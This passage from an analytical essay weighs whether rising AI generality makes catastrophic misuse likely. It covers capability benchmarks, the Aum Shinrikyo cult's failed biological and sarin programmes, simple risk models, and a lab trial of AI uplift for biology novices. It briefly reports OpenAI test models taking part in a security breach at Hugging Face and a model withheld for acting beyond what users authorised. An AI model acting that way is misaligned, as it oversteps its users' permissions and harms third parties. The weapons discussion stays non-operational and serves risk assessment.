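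The two measures show roughly the same rate of progress. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every four months, as METR found. Both organisations test the same companies' models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How well is not how widely

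Epoch AI's index is closer to a measure of skill than of generality, but greater skill can widen the range of tasks a model can do. A model that fixes one software bug in twenty can't do a programmer's job, but one that fixes nineteen in twenty may be able to. A rise across many different benchmarks is therefore indirect evidence of growing generality, though it covers only tasks that someone has thought to test and can score from zero to one.

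Robotics provides more direct evidence. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that the model beat most AI systems built to control robots and improved even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. If that is right, a system built largely for language and code has learned to do a new kind of work.

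Whether such gains carry over to untested tasks depends partly on whether a model's abilities share a common factor. Epoch AI compares this to human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and an IQ score summarises what the tests have in common. If AI abilities share a strong common factor, progress in mathematics and coding is a reason to expect progress at planning an attack, even though nobody publishes a benchmark for that.

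But the index can't settle the question, because Epoch AI assumes a single underlying capability when it fits the scores. If some models do better at mathematics than their overall scores predict and others do worse, one number is not enough to describe their capabilities. There is at least some variation of this kind, since Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 can perform on mathematics like one with a general score of 160. Highly specialised models can score low overall despite being very capable in their own field.

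Even a strong common factor in models' scores wouldn't show that getting better at one task makes a model better at another. The scores could also rise together because companies with more money and better data improve their models at many tasks at once. A skill that no company trains for might stay weak.

Some skills do lag far behind others. *Claude Fable 5.2*, which presents Anthropic's own results for the model, reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, but 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which is built from real freelance projects. The lower score is still more than double Fable 5.1's 17.9%, so a weaker skill can improve quickly while remaining far behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees,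 not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

Ramez Naam's September 2026 post *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* also finds a gap between benchmarks and real work. On his reading, OpenAI's models had shown little change on the company's real research tasks during 2026. His post predates GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the company's safety report, notes that OpenAI has since classed Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. That classification concerns what the model can do, and is compatible with slow progress on the tasks Naam looked at.

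AI capabilities have improved unevenly because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can quickly test whether code runs, but nobody can check as quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice, and Newsroom America reports that gains there have been harder to get. In the November post *AI #196*, the commentator thezvi credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with proving the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, but also calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. If the proof holds, it is an extreme example of the same pattern, because software can check every line.

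### Three forecasts in one

People who call the first premise near-certain may have any of these forecasts in mind:

- AI systems will do a wider range of tasks than they do now.
- The range will widen at a rate that one can predict.
- It will come to include the particular abilities that a catastrophe needs.

The forecast of a wider range is by far the safest. The trend has lasted more than three years and several competing companies have contributed to it, so it does not depend on one laboratory's luck. If the leading companies stopped tomorrow, that would do little about the abilities that already exist. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157 on the index, about what the world's best model had scored in February or March. The true gap between open-weight models and the best models may be larger, because Epoch AI sees some evidence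 that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

Still, development depends on what people decide, and in 2026 OpenAI, a leading AI company, twice slowed down. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company paused some model development for two weeks in the summer after models it was testing took part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised. It also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

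A company can therefore slow down even during a commercial race. But these pauses lasted weeks or, at most, about two months. Anthropic released the record-breaking Fable 5.2 before OpenAI had a replacement ready, and OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. A lasting halt would need competitors, and probably governments, to act together. Such a halt may be unlikely, but anyone who uses the generality-and-misuse argument to call for one can't also treat rising generality as inevitable.

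Predicting the rate is much harder. Epoch AI did find that the best score had risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The slope was 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. But a forecaster who extended the slower line in mid-2024 would have been badly wrong within months.

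The slope may be changing again. A line rising 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score in June would have reached about 168 by early November, but Fable 5.2 scored 174. Bogaart and colleagues call this "just one data point". One possible cause is that AI now helps to build AI. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as 3. The published version of METR's study is heavily redacted.

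METR measured such help in a small experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which came out only four months earlier, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with one task. Models are strongest on tasks like this one, where a computer can measure the result, and the experiment didn't test choosing what to work on, which is also part of research.

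There is also reason to expect a slowdown. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new computing capacity companies install has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. So far, though, capability gains have sped up while growth in computing slowed, so the pace of capability gains does not simply follow growth in computing.

From 174 in November 2026, the best score would rise to about 232 by the end of 2030 if it grew by 14 points a year, and to about 199 if it grew by 6. The gap between those forecasts is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A long pause would keep the score below 199, and AI that accelerates its own development would push it above 232. No one knows what a model with a score of 232 could do, because the scale has no fixed meaning beyond the models that people have already tested.

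The argument depends most on the forecast that AI will acquire the abilities needed for a catastrophe, which is also the forecast that a trend in average scores supports least. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) arranges harms on a spectrum according to the level of ability they require. Large-scale phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money, needed models little better than those of early 2025, because its main obstacle was the cost of researching each victim. Mass surveillance needed slightly better models than phishing did. Helping one person make a bioweapon is much further along the spectrum, among the harms he associates with systems that outperform people at nearly everything.

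Carlini also argues against being reassured by harmless models. In 2019 he went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that the company's caution about GPT-2, an early language model, was unreasonable. He now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", since GPT-2 was harmless only because it was too incompetent to do damage, and its harmlessness was therefore no evidence about its successors.

The uneven record suggests that dangerous skills will arrive at different times, although the better the common factor explains AI abilities, the more likely these skills are to arrive with the rest. Breaking into a computer resembles the tasks on which models improve fastest, because it is easy to check whether the attacker got in. Holding on to power after a coup depends on judging how people will react, and no computer can grade those judgments. Making a pathogen probably falls in between, because some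 of the work is technical but experiments are slow to check. In one biology exercise, Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards.

Models also make mistakes that an unskilled user might not notice. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on a knowledge test, meaning that Astra often gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, instead of declining to answer. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, so this obstacle to misuse is shrinking too.

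None of this makes dangerous abilities unlikely, but they are far less certain than a wider range of tasks.

### Is generality needed at all?

A different objection is that the first premise is stronger than it needs to be. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, accepts that the risk of losing control of AI depends on highly general systems, but argues that many other serious risks do not. For example, an ill-intentioned biologist needs only a model that is very good at biology. The article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest. If so, someone who doubts that AI will ever be general still has reason to worry.

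The point is sound as far as it goes, and it makes the case for concern depend less on any trend in generality. But the article's comparison with a toddler holding a gun is misleading, because a loaded gun is a finished weapon and a model with dangerous knowledge supplies only part of one. Someone has to supply the rest, and in the biologist example that person is already an expert.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has six stages, from choosing a weapon to using it, and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all six is about 1.6%. A narrow tool that raises the chance at one stage to 95% raises the overall chance to about 3%. A general system that raises the chance at every stage to 70% raises the overall chance to about 12%.

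For an expert, by contrast, a narrow tool can help more than the general system. Suppose she has a 95% chance at five of the stages but only 5% at the sixth, for an overall chance of about 4%. A narrow tool that raises the weak stage to 95% brings her to about 73%, while the general system, which raises that stage only to 70%, brings her to about 54%. Narrow AI is therefore enough to make a few skilled people far more dangerous, but generality matters more for the much larger number who lack most of the necessary skills.

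Generality also makes access harder to control. The maker of a specialised biological model could restrict it to laboratories and check who works there. A general model has to serve people who want help with homework, contracts and code, and its maker can't vet them all in the same way. Because such a model learns many things at once, a company trying to improve a commercial product may also unintentionally give it a dangerous ability.

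## Aum Shinrikyo: how predictable is an attempt at mass killing?

The argument's second premise, that some people use any powerful tool to do harm, is close to certain if it covers every kind of misuse. Fraudsters take up each new technology, including AI, but fraud is not a catastrophe. Leaving aside seizures of power, which governments and companies are better placed to attempt, a catastrophe from misuse requires someone to try to kill people on an enormous scale, and very few people have ever tried. Those who think such an attempt is predictable often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

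### From yoga to nerve gas

Nobody seems to have questioned the cult's leading members closely about their biological weapons until Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed them, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on those interviews and on his early work for the study.

The cult grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. He had about 4,000 followers by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan alone by 1995. By then the cult also had some two dozen properties in Japan and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Nielsen notes that many recruits were educated people in their twenties and thirties, and that some had expertise in science and technology.

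Asahara at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it. Finally he taught that they should cause it. This last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

The killing had begun before that. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. When the dead man's best friend then tried to leave the cult, members killed him. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave.

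Some of the cult's weapons projects were fantasy. Members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its biological programme was more serious. The man in charge had done doctoral studies in virology, another senior member was a medical doctor, and the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In 1990 members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they hoped was a deadly toxin near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. In 1993 they tried to spread anthrax. As far as anyone knows, neither attack made anyone ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

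The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto to try to kill judges hearing a case against the cult. The attack killed eight people, the last of whom died in 2008, and harmed more than 500 others. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on three underground lines in Tokyo during the rush hour. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) gives 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. Other counts give 14 deaths and as few as 1,000 injuries.

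Both sarin attacks had a practical purpose as well as any religious one their planners had. The first targeted judges, and the second was partly meant to disrupt a police investigation. The biological attacks, though they hurt nobody, are therefore stronger evidence that people will attempt killing on a vast scale. The members who drove the trucks in those attacks seem to have been willing to poison anyone nearby.

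### Why it fell so far short

Bleek finds so many reasons for the biological programme's failure that fixing any one of them would probably not have saved it. The cult most likely never had a dangerous organism. If it had obtained one, it would have struggled to grow it and then to spread it without poisoning its own members.

Much of this came from a lack of practical skill. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Researchers call this *tacit knowledge*, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. The head of the biological programme didn't have enough of it despite his doctoral education, because he had studied viruses and had little practice with bacteria.

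Secrecy added to the cult's difficulties. It avoided legitimate suppliers because investigators might trace the orders, so it had to use poorer material. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the others thought a raid was imminent and dismantled their weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed. Secrecy also limited how the cult could use its thousands of followers. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and many of the followers who staffed the production sites probably didn't know what they were making.

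The leaders were also impatient. They abandoned projects for new ones before solving the technical problems, and Asahara largely set the timetable on a whim. In 1990, mice exposed to the supposed toxin showed no ill effects, but members still sprayed it around Tokyo.

Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts this, but he agrees that successful bioterrorism is harder than people often suggest. He cautions that the cult's bungling explains its failure about as well as the difficulty of the task does, and that a later group might bungle less. Nobody stopped the programme, either. In 1993 police collected samples after people living near one of the cult's buildings complained of a foul smell, but nobody tested the samples until after the Tokyo attack.

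Even with its chemical weapon, the cult killed about twenty people in two sarin attacks, far fewer than it might have. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people. That figure is second-hand and presumably assumes that every dose reaches a victim.

### How many people want this?

The fullest treatment of the question is *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), a study of terrorists who aim to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private belief system, but they do not estimate how many.

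Kallenborn and Ackerman take comfort from how hard it is to find partners for existential harm. One person would find such harm much harder to do than several people working together, but the members of a group usually have to share the motive, and few ideologies can unite people behind ending the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin, an extreme environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease of the planet, and the philosophical view that ending all life would be a kindness because it would end all suffering. They know of no group that has explicitly adopted the third.

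Aum is a real example of the first, and RISE, a group in Chicago in the 1970s, is one of the second. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* reports that RISE wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally conscious revolutionaries. It describes such motives as "by no means common among terrorists". Most terrorists have "constituencies and things they want to achieve", as Kallenborn puts it in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023).

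*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates four goals among people who want to end the world: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Aum's leaders hoped for a war that they would survive, so a weapon certain to kill everyone would have defeated their purpose. This matters to the generality-and-misuse argument only for the risk of extinction, because an apocalyptic war with survivors would still be a catastrophe.

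Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the chance of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. But they are confident in large part because the ambition of the groups they study has "vastly outweighed their capability", and they say that advances in AI and other technologies may lower the barriers considerably. Feltes (2021) reports that researchers on chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism similarly rate it as improbable because the weapons are hard to acquire. Estimates that rest on this difficulty can't reassure us about AI, because the fear is that AI will reduce it.

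Another approach ignores motives and extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* does this in a calculation it calls "naive", which assumes that chemical and biological attacks become about a third as likely with each tenfold increase in deaths. The chance that a given attack kills more than *x* people is then 1/√*x*. At one attack a year, the annual chance is about 0.3% for more than 100,000 deaths and 0.0014% for more than five billion.

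The first figure matches the median expert's estimate for human-caused epidemics of that size in the survey by Williams and colleagues, but this may be a coincidence. The calculation extrapolates from a pattern among small attacks across many orders of magnitude. It also uses Aum as an example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties, which is correct only if casualties include the injured. Measured by deaths alone, the Tokyo attack was roughly a hundred times smaller.

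### Could AI supply the missing competence?

Sceptics can argue more generally that people able to carry out a catastrophic attack have usually spent years training and working with colleagues, and tend to have careers and families to lose. The people who would welcome the apocalypse tend to be isolated or deluded. If few people have both the intent and the ability, the second premise is true but does little to show that a catastrophe is likely.

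Nielsen partly agrees. He thinks that the intent to end the world is more common than most people assume, but that those who have it are often mentally ill and not especially competent. He offers no data for either claim. Aum fits the pattern only loosely, since it attracted scientists and doctors, who then worked under a leader with poor judgement. Nielsen worries that superintelligent AI could "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence", so that ability would no longer depend on training, colleagues or temperament.

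The cult's history suggests that AI would fix some of its weaknesses but not others. A model that is good at finding faults in laboratory work could supply whatever part of the cult's virologist's missing experience can be put into words. It could also make secrecy easier, because a group with its own copy of an open-weight model would not need to recruit a specialist who might go to the police.

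Haste and bad judgement are harder to fix with advice. The cult's members went ahead even though tests on mice had already shown that they had no poison. A system with enough agency to do most of the work itself, including checking the results, would weaken this obstacle, because success would depend less on its user's patience.

AI might most change who counts as a threat. Kallenborn and Ackerman are reassured that an attempt requires a group and that few beliefs can hold such a group together. If an AI system could replace most of the group, an attempt would require only the handful of individuals whose existence they consider almost certain. No evidence yet shows that AI can do this for an attack of that size, but if it could, the low historical rate of attempts would be a poor guide to the future.

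### A million people, one in a million

A simple model separates the rarity of the intent from the difficulty of the act:

yearly catastrophes = N × a × s

N is the number of people with access to a sufficiently capable system, a is each person's yearly chance of attempting a catastrophe, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people have access and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year. The model then gives an average of one attempt a year, and at least one attempt within ten years is practically certain. The chance of a catastrophe over those ten years is about 1% if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and about 63% if one in ten does.

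Both cases assume the strongest form of the second premise, that someone will certainly try to kill on a catastrophic scale, yet their results differ by a factor of more than sixty. The whole difference comes from s, which neither premise determines. Trials that measure uplift provide much more direct evidence about s.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, published a model of the same form. Sotos is a physician, and his paper is partly about why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. In his model, E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that any one of them does so. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

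(1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting E equal to N and P equal to a × s gives the same 1% and 63% as before. But Sotos counts only people who can carry out the whole attack and assumes that the weapon never fails once used, so s is implicit in his choice of whom to count. His P also includes accidents and folly, so his risk is broader than misuse.

Sotos puts the present value of E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Civilisation has survived their arsenals for some sixty years, but that is weak evidence that people with such power don't use it. If each leader had a 1% chance every year of starting a civilisation-ending war, there would still be a 30% chance of sixty years without one.

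Sotos expects biotechnology to greatly increase E, the number of people who could end civilisation. He found that about 180,000 people had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and he uses this count as a rough proxy for how many could exploit some future weapon. If E were 10,000 and each person's chance of ending civilisation in a given year, P, were one in ten million, the risk would reach 1% in ten years. From numbers like these he predicts that civilisation will last decades to centuries. But most geneticists can't make such a weapon now, and P is a guess.

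For biology, the historical record allows a crude check on a. Bleek counts only two known efforts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread biological weapons of this kind: Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American media and Congress in 2001. Two attempts in about twenty years among perhaps 180,000 qualified people is roughly one attempt per two million qualified people per year. The rate would be higher if there were fewer qualified people in the 1990s, as there probably were, or if some attempts stayed secret. It would be lower if we counted only attempts at a catastrophe, since letters are unlikely to kill on that scale. An a of one in a million is therefore not absurd, but two cases are too few for a more exact estimate.

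### When attempts are not independent

Sotos assumes that people act independently of one another, that E and P stay constant, and that near misses change nothing. He acknowledges that the last two are simplifications. The independence assumption fits Aum worst. The cult sprayed its biological agents many times, but if none of the batches contained anything dangerous, the later attempts could not have succeeded and should not be counted as new, independent chances of success.

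Attackers who rely on the same AI model would share its mistakes. A thousand of them might all fail if the model's plan had a fatal flaw, and many might succeed if the plan worked. Suppose s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. The ten-year risk is then the average of 1% and 63%, or 32%. Putting the average value of s into the formula gives about 40%, which is too high because it ignores the possibility that every attempt has the same low chance of success.

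Attempts can also influence one another, which can raise or lower the risk. A famous attack may inspire imitators, while a narrow escape may lead governments to tighten their defences. Aum's failures did little to discourage it, and Bleek thinks that getting away with its early crimes emboldened it.

Using a single value of s is another simplification, since a government laboratory and a lone amateur have very different chances. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a chain of steps that a few powerful actors and many weak ones might try to complete. In their model, if an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

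Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes five steps, and that a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each one and a weak actor 10%. The strong actor would succeed 59% of the time and the weak actor once in 100,000 attempts. If an AI system reliably completed three of the steps, the strong actor's chance would rise only to 81%, while the weak actor's would rise a thousandfold, to one in 100. If there were ten thousand weak actors for every strong one, and each made one attempt, the weak actors' share of successful attacks would rise from about a seventh to nearly all.

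## A laboratory trial with novices: does a capable model make a capable attacker?

Most people who wanted to start an epidemic would fail. The N × a × s model represents this difficulty with s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and people worry about AI in biology largely because it could raise s. An AI model that knows a lot of biology may not raise s much, because it may still fall short of the capability threshold for the person using it. Researchers have tested this once with a large group of people in a real laboratory.

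### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, organised the trial, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, four-fifths of them undergraduates. All were novices at laboratory work, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields.

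The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. They could search, watch videos and read forums, but not post questions, and the network blocked AI tools. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3; GPT-5 was added in August. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before learning their group.

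Each participant then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers taught them only how to work safely. They set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The first task was an exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure genetic material. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

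### Nine successes

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

The trial can't rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

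The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 27%, as the median forecaster in a companion survey expected, about 21 of the 77 people should have finished, and a result as low as four would almost never happen by chance.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. It gave an uplift of about 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The same statistical model put the uplift for the core sequence at 1.32, well below the nearly 2.9 that would result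 from multiplying 1.42 across three tasks in a row.

The trial showed other signs of modest help. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, so the final success rate may understate how much AI would help a patient person.

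The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and a list of available materials that included the right ones, and they never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. But they each had only about 156 hours, and they used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

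As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), estimates that it cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, and thinks people who can run such a study are scarcer than money. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. The organiser proposes running a trial like this about every six months.

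### The same models on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) came out in the same month as the trial's results and seems to contradict them. In the study, 57 biology novices worked on difficult problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered, though the experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes per question.

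The models don't explain the difference between the studies, since o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 appeared in both. The tasks were different. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants had to produce answers, which a model can write by itself. A participant could do well by passing on the model's answer, but many did worse than that, and the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them.

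The same loss appears on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI averaged 28%. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61% working alone, about as well as teams of top virologists. The novices had older models, which explains some of the gap. Still, if people leave much of a model's ability unused on a written test, they are likely to leave more of it unused when they also have to do the experiment.

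Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, argues that the models should still be taken seriously. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he says that typing a question and getting everything synthesised is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing. The trial bears directly on this claim because it compared AI with search. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as everyone else.

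### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's virologist lacked when he tried to grow bacteria. Some of the trial's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and someone learning to handle living cells would understandably rather watch than read.

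Yet the cell task counts against the explanation. It depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people normally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of those without AI managed it. Far fewer people could join DNA or produce the virus. Joining DNA depends heavily on information, because participants have to work out which pieces and chemicals to use, and the models frequently gave wrong answers on this task.

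Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) come to a similar view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, in which SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models' advice was often incorrect, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

Why the novices failed matters for any forecast. If they failed only because they lacked manual skill, better models would help little until someone automated the work. But developers can fix bad advice, and apparently have begun to. In Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison, a model from 2026 recommended the right materials and method where one from mid-2025 had recommended the wrong ones. Nobody has shown, however, that novices who receive the better advice finish more often.

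They might not, because some of the trouble came from the users. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using technical language and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts are relevant. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and it takes some knowledge to recognize those errors. Two in five participants with AI never showed a model a photograph of their work. Participants who used AI more did not do detectably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the participants with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

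Trained scientists are in a different position. OpenAI reports that in a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, GPT-5 made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. This shows that a model of the same generation could be useful in the laboratory when someone competent carried out its suggestions. But it is a company's account of its own model on one harmless procedure, and it does not show that AI would help anyone make a weapon. The METR post argues that many of the most important threats involve expert teams, and that trials with them will be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

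The trial therefore provides little evidence about attackers who start with most of the skills. This omission is serious because Aum had scientists and doctors, and a narrow improvement can help an expert more than a beginner.

### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Companies usually plan to release a model within days or weeks of finishing its training, which is far too soon for an eight-week trial. So they rely on benchmarks and smaller tests of their own. This worked well enough while models did worse than experts, because a poor score was good evidence that a model could not help much. But as the trial showed, a score above the experts' is weaker evidence that a model can help substantially. Companies therefore have to decide what to do about models that these tests can no longer show to be safe.

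Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached only CB-1. A model below CB-2 can still be quite dangerous. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both judgements can be right, but only if significant help for a capable group can fall short of CB-2, and Anthropic decides where that threshold lies.

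OpenAI has applied the "High" level of its framework to biology since July 2025 as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help does not show that it has occurred. When OpenAI adopted the precaution, 77 people in Cambridge were using some of its best models without classifiers, and nearly all of them failed to complete the core tasks.

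The precaution can still be justified. Safeguards take months to build, as the METR post points out, and a company that waited for a trial to reveal a danger would have none ready. But a "High" rating doesn't prove that AI can turn a novice into a bioterrorist.

The companies make these decisions about their own products. They have commercial reasons to set the thresholds high, and perhaps some reason to advertise how powerful their models are. The evidence behind the ratings has also been thin. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of planning with Claude 4 contributed to its stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4, and that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

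Outsiders have checked some of the evidence, but not the verdicts. SecureBio builds tests whose results anyone can compare with a company's claims, and in December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that leading models could reliably write relevant laboratory protocols. The Cambridge trial is the most demanding check so far, but even it was not fully independent of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, although Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design. Righetti, another senior author, also produced some of the best-known estimates of AI-related epidemic risk. The main result shows no sign of any bias he may have had towards finding a danger.

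Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab could make outside checks more frequent, but it will depend heavily on the companies whose models it needs to examine.

### What advice can't supply

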